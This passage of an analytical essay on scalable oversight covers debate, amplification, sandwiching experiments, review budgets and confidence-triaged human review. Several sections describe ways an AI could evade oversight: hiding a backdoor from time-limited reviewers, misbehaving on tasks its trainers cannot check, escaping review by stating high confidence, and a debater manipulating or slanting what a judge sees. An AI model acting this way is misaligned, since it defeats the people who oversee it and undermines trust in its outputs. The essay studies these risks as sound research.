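The method also rejects some correct arguments. It works for an honest Alice only if her argument is stable, meaning that small doubts about the subclaims cannot add up to a large doubt about the conclusion. Formally, if each subclaim has at most a probability ε of being wrong, the conclusion must have at most a probability ρε of changing, for some fairly small ρ. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies support it has a ρ of 4. A conclusion that needs all ten of its subclaims has a ρ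 of 10, and a long mathematical proof can have a much higher ρ. The protocol rejects both correct but fragile arguments and obfuscated ones because it cannot distinguish them. This is safer than accepting both, but people would still have to evaluate those cases some other way.

### Judges who can be swayed

All these theorems need a judge who gets the last small question right, or at least right on average. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how easily rhetoric moves human judges. They had 369 people each read a debate between two language models about who was guilty in a detective story. In most of the debates, one side used a manipulative style, such as padding, jargon, logical fallacies or repeated appeals to its opening framing. The manipulative style moved verdicts towards the side using it by 8.6 percentage points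 on average, whether or not that side was right. The study was too small to show which styles worked.

The order of speaking seemed to matter more. Judges were right 63% of the time when the side with the true culprit spoke first, and 41% of the time when it spoke second. Only 30% could identify the manipulative side afterwards. Participants had to spend a minimum time on each speech, and Liu and colleagues excluded anyone who read faster than 400 words a minute, so more time alone might not have fixed these errors. They also selected debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, and had no group that judged without a debate. The results therefore show that rhetoric can still sway judges in a debate, but not whether debate helps or hurts their judgment overall.

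A debater can also influence a judge who reaches the right verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) give the example of a debate about whether a bridge is unsafe. Alice correctly argues that it is, but she chooses evidence that also suggests the cause was neglected maintenance, which nobody asked her to prove. They show mathematically that a debater can slant each report slightly enough to avoid losing, yet reveal a lot about a second question over many rounds. A judge who reads very little depends heavily on whoever chooses what to show. Their partial remedy lets Alice's opponent, Bob, challenge a pattern across several rounds, but this gives the judge more to check and takes up some of the time that debate was supposed to save.

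### Amplification, debate and Simon's four claims

Amplification and debate give different results under Simon's rule that a helper must reduce what people read. In amplification, the model X meets the rule once it is competent, because it can absorb a 100-page document and return a few short answers. Early in training, X gives the human H useless answers to read. Later, H′, a model trained to imitate H, removes most of H's reading. Debate gives the judge more to read than a bare answer would, but less than the whole argument.

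The software company's engineers have only 3.6 minutes for each change. If they could settle a debate about each change in two minutes, they would cover every change in just over 13 hours a day, and debate would pass even the strict version of Simon's rule. At five minutes each, they would need 33 hours a day, but they have only 24. Liu and colleagues allowed 15 minutes for a practice round, one debate of six speeches and some questionnaires, which suggests that 3.6 minutes would be tight. The 2026 work on query complexity comes closest to the rule because it designs the whole procedure around how much the judge can leave unread, though none of its seven references is to Simon.

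Debate also fits the claim that attention should go where it is most valuable, since Bob's job is to find the step most worth checking. Simon wrote of allocating attention among an "overabundance of information sources" (reprinted in Dey, 2015, *Herbert Simon — Information consumes attention*), and in debate two such sources compete to direct it. Amplification samples the questions that reach H and has no similar mechanism for choosing them.

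The two 2018 papers only partly support the claim that abundant AI output makes human attention scarce. Both discuss material too large for one person to take in, but this is usually the material a question is about, not large amounts of AI output. The 2026 paper comes much closer to the claim, because it opens by saying that AI systems "produce vast quantities of data" and that comparatively little human feedback has to supervise them.

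It is less clear whether human attention is the binding limit. The 2018 papers start from tasks that people lack the ability to judge, but both methods assume that a hard judgment breaks down into small ones that people can make. If so, a large enough team with enough time could reach the answer, and the shortage is partly one of time. Amplification aims to train a model that approximates an "exponentially large team" of copies of H, and the 2023 debate theorem requires an argument that people could check in full. If a judgment can't be broken down this way, as may be true of an expert's intuition, neither method reduces the problem to a shortage of time.

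## Too little time or too little ability: what Bowman et al. changed

The cleaning company could have solved its problem by paying for more inspectors. Each inspector could tell a well-cleaned office from a badly cleaned one, so a hundred of them working for a year could have checked all 100,000 cleanings. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) cites the 2016 paper when introducing scalable oversight, but defines the term as supervising systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task". A hundred inspectors checking such a system might all give the same wrong verdict.

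Bowman and colleagues want supervision that keeps working when a model knows things people don't, or when it tries to mislead them. Their definition doesn't mention cost or how often people can check. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah co-wrote both papers, so the change probably wasn't a misreading. The 2018 papers on amplification and debate had already shifted the focus to tasks too hard for one person to judge, and the 2022 paper made that difficulty part of the definition.

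### Sandwiching a model between amateurs and experts

In 2022, no AI system outperformed people across the board, which made it hard to test ways of supervising such a system. In a 2021 essay, *The case for aligning narrowly superhuman models*, Ajeya Cotra had proposed a workaround called sandwiching, which uses a model that is more capable than the people supervising it but less capable than experts. As Bowman and colleagues describe it, the non-experts try to get reliable work out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts take part only at the end, to check how well the non-experts did.

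Cotra's example is medical advice. A large language model has learned from more medical research than any doctor, but also from debunked studies and uninformed posts. Cotra asks whether people with no medical training can get only sound advice from the model without consulting a doctor or textbook. They might ask for the same advice in many different ways and accept only the advice that stays the same. Doctors would then assess the results.

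If the non-experts fail, researchers change the method and try again. They want a method that will work the first time it is used on a system that outperforms every expert, because nobody could catch that system's mistakes.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version in which participants could chat with a model but not retrain it, and an answer key replaced the experts. The model was a 52-billion-parameter assistant from the AI company Anthropic. The multiple-choice questions came from two sets. MMLU is drawn largely from practice tests for school, university and professional exams, and QuALITY tests how well people understand texts of about 5,000 words, many of them short stories.

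Five people worked on each task. They answered 100 questions with the assistant and then a different 100 without it. The results cover four of the five.

| Accuracy | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| One person alone (average) | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Assistant alone | 57.2% | 59.2% |
| Assistant alone, best of 20 attempts at reasoning | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| One person with the assistant (average) | 75.4% | 76.8% |
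| Group vote without the assistant | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Group vote with the assistant | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

### One task for each shortage

Bowman and colleagues don't put it this way, but their two tasks match the shortages of time and ability quite well. MMLU participants had no time limit but lacked knowledge, and since they couldn't use outside sources, more time would not have taught them a subject like property law. QuALITY participants could understand the stories, but they had five minutes for a text that usually takes 15 to 30 minutes to read.

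The two participants left out of the results fit this reading. Without the assistant, one scored 84% on MMLU and the other 89% on QuALITY, far above everyone else. The researchers suspected that the first was unusually good at trivia and the second at speed-reading, which would mean that the first didn't lack ability and the second didn't lack time.

The assistant helped more when people lacked time than when they lacked ability. On QuALITY, it raised the accuracy of the group vote from 50% to 86%, more than four-fifths of the way to what a group achieved with no time limit. On MMLU, it raised accuracy from 66% to 78%, half the way to the 90% that the test's creators expected from a committee of experts.

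The model's help also affected people's confidence differently on the two datasets. On QuALITY, average confidence rose from 38% to 75%, close to their accuracy. On MMLU, it rose from 54% to 80% and overtook their accuracy. Calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy, fell from 17 points to 7 on QuALITY but rose from 6 to 12 on MMLU.

The likely reason is that a hurried reader can still check the assistant's claims against the text. QuALITY participants asked the assistant for a quotation and then searched the story for it. MMLU participants had no text to search, so they checked the assistant's answers for consistency. Some asked about each answer option as a separate true-or-false question and restarted the conversation in between, so that an earlier mistake wouldn't affect later answers.

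This only catches errors that vary from one conversation to the next. One question asked which leadership style got the most work out of people in a 1939 experiment by the psychologist Kurt Lewin and his colleagues. The assistant named democratic leadership in one conversation and rejected authoritarian leadership in another. The participant chose democratic, but the answer in the key was authoritarian. On 84 of the 100 MMLU questions, the group vote reached the highest possible confidence, and about 16 of those answers were wrong.

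This comparison is only suggestive, because there were four people per task and the two tasks differ in many other ways. Leaving out the strongest participants also made it harder to notice cases where the assistant didn't help. Participants saw the right answer after each question, which real overseers would not. Their accuracy with the assistant rose by only 0.7% on average between the first and second halves, though. Bowman and colleagues don't consider the method reliable enough for high-stakes use.

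The paper does not cite Simon. On QuALITY, the assistant follows his rule that a helper should reduce what people read, because it takes in a whole story and returns a few short answers. On MMLU it breaks the rule, because participants had conversations averaging 11 turns when they would otherwise have read only a question and four options. Those conversations may be worthwhile for people who lack knowledge, but they use up attention.

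### The case for time

Buck Shlegeris, a co-author of the amplification paper, thinks people who talk about scalable oversight often overlook its main use. In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (2024), he accepts that an AI system might do things too subtle for anyone to understand, but he considers the more central case to be a system that takes a great many actions. People would eventually understand any one of these actions if they spent long enough on it, but they don't have time to do that for all of them. Oversight techniques then help by giving better judgments for the same human time, or equally good judgments for less.

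Shlegeris's argument depends on the oversight budget for each action. Suppose one of the software company's engineers could find a cleverly hidden backdoor in a change after 40 hours of work. The company's three engineers together have that much time every two days, but they have to review 400 changes a day. Each change therefore gets 3.6 minutes, less than a six-hundredth of the time needed to find the backdoor. Shlegeris expects much of the danger to come from early powerful systems that aren't that much smarter than people. He finds it implausible that such a system could hide a dangerous action from a project that used all its resources to examine it, but very plausible that it could hide one from a reviewer with an ordinary budget.

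The size of that budget depends partly on how many labels a model needs in training. If larger models learn from fewer labels, developers can spend more on each label. Shlegeris asked for research on this tradeoff, and Mallen and Belrose published experiments on it later that year. Shlegeris also suggested that researchers imagine a future in which they can still label a few actions themselves, with difficulty and at great expense.

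Oversight can also be too slow because people produce too few verdicts for a given budget (low throughput) or because each verdict takes too long to arrive (high latency). If ten reviewers each need a day per action, they produce ten verdicts a day. Hiring ten more doubles the throughput, but the AI system still waits a day for permission to act. Training on the system's latest behaviour also works less well when labels arrive late. Simon's argument is mostly about throughput, although the Foreign Office's slow teletypes were a latency problem, and solving it put more burden on the readers.

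One of the researchers behind the 2023 debate theorem agreed with Shlegeris in a comment and called the theorem the purest quantitative case. But the researcher thought that obfuscated arguments, whose flaws neither debater can find, bring back a part of the problem that isn't quantitative.

### The case for ability

In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks* (2023), Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, described a ceiling on human evaluation. As AI improves, it can do harder tasks, but the difficulty of the tasks that people can reliably evaluate stays the same. Leike expected training on human feedback to start failing once AI's tasks reach that difficulty. A bigger budget would not raise the ceiling much, since it would buy more people with the same abilities.

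His main example, a model that writes an entire code base, is less clear-cut. People will miss subtle bugs in the code, but they can easily confirm a bug that a second model points out, so much of the difficulty is the time it takes to search. His comment on economic policy is better evidence for a lack of ability, because he doubted that anyone has a good system for working out which policies are good.

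Leike proposed extending what people can evaluate in stages. People first train an assistant on tasks they can evaluate directly. They then use its help to evaluate harder tasks, train a better assistant on those, and repeat. But they soon depend on assistants whose work they can't check. A model might also be better than its trainers at telling which tasks they can evaluate, and misbehave on the others. Researchers can't use sandwiching to find out whether the later stages work, because it needs experts they can trust.

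The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they are about different systems. Shlegeris is explicit that his argument concerns models not far above human level, while Leike's ceiling matters more as models get further beyond that level. The distinction between too little time and too little ability also disappears at the extreme. Shlegeris points out that checking a subtle enough action would cost more than the entire AI project, and then there is no practical difference between "we can't afford to" and "we never could". The distinction does matter for the backdoor that takes 40 hours to find, because the company can find it by working out which change to examine, without a smarter engineer.

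### How much review is enough?

For some work, a machine can do the checking. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with Claude, the company's AI, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines long. At ten seconds a line, one person would need more than 23 working years to read it. But he wrote the released proof in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, as they reported in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). People still have to make sure that the theorem the computer checked is the Riemann hypothesis,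 but that statement is short. Machine checking removes most of the shortage of both time and ability here, but only because mathematics has an exact standard for a correct proof.

Most work has no such standard, so people have to review some of it. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, measured how much. They had 16 AI systems audit 750 medical cases, answering questions such as whether a patient in intensive care developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Each system gave a verdict and stated its confidence. Verdicts above a chosen confidence level would go through automatically, and a clinician would review the rest. If *c* is the share that goes through, *a* the accuracy of those verdicts and *h* the share of reviewed cases that end up right, overall reliability is

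*R* = *c* × *a* + (1 − *c*) × *h*.

On their own, GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time and Claude Sonnet 5 72.5%. Qualifying at a target of 76% reliability required human review of 39.2% of GPT-5.4's cases and 29.6% of Sonnet 5's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. Sonnet 5's stated confidence predicted its mistakes better. The formula implies that about 84% of its unreviewed verdicts were right, compared with about 78% of GPT-5.4's.

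Comparisons at a single target are rough, because many systems use only a few confidence levels. Gemini-3.1-Pro used five, and could qualify only if people reviewed everything.

This study counts the time that review takes and represents reviewers' ability with *h*, the share of reviewed cases that end up right. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that *h* was 90% and didn't measure it. Under that assumption, no amount of review can raise reliability above 90%, and at a target of 85%, every system needs people to review more than 90% of its cases. The assumption is fairly optimistic. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone. Bowman and colleagues found the opposite, but their participants still got nearly a quarter of the questions wrong.

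*READY or Not* credits scalable oversight research, specifically the 2016 paper, with the idea that supervision is "a costly, budgeted resource". This gives the field too much credit, since Simon wrote about allocating scarce attention 45 years earlier. Chatrath and colleagues trace their own method, in which a machine passes on the cases it is unsure about, to a 1970 paper by C. K. Chow, but their survey of earlier work doesn't mention Simon.

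### Simon's other argument

Some recent papers on AI do draw on Simon explicitly, but on bounded rationality. Cao (2025), in *The Alignment Bottleneck*, treats a person giving feedback as a communication channel. What people want becomes a judgment in their heads, the judgment becomes feedback, and each step can carry only so much information. Suppose there are *M* equally likely things a person might want, the feedback carries at most *C* bits about which it is, and every wrong guess counts as one error. The error rate is then at least

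1 − (*C* + 1) / log₂(*M*).

With 1,024 possibilities and four bits of feedback, a system gets at least half of its guesses wrong. Cao concludes that more labels can't overcome this limit. That is true if each guess relies on one piece of feedback and the extra labels concern other cases. If several people independently judged the same case, their combined feedback could carry more information, which would lower the minimum error rate. More human time would therefore help, as long as the people didn't all make the same mistake.

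*The Alignment Bottleneck* cites Simon's 1955 paper on rational choice, not his 1971 paper on attention. This suits its argument, which concerns a limit that applies to each judgment, even when a person has only one to make.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, comes closer to the 1971 argument. He also starts from bounded rationality, but counts human attention among the things an AI agent spends, along with computation, money and risk. He wants computer scientists to think of oversight as "attention allocation" instead of giving commands, partly because agents keep acting when nobody is watching.

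The weakness of this arrangement is that Foster's agent helps decide when to call on its own supervisor, whereas Simon wanted an organization's designers to decide what reached its members. The medical audits have the same weakness, because a system that is confidently wrong gets no review. A system trying to avoid review would only need to state high confidence.

In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute treat the two shortages as separate problems. Their list of five bottlenecks in human supervision includes both "limited attention and throughput" and "expertise-limited verification". Like Simon, whom they don't name in the abstract, they connect abundance with scarcity, warning that AI systems "produce ever more behaviour to monitor". Geoffrey Irving, a co-author, had treated the expense of human time as a side issue in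 his 2018 debate paper.
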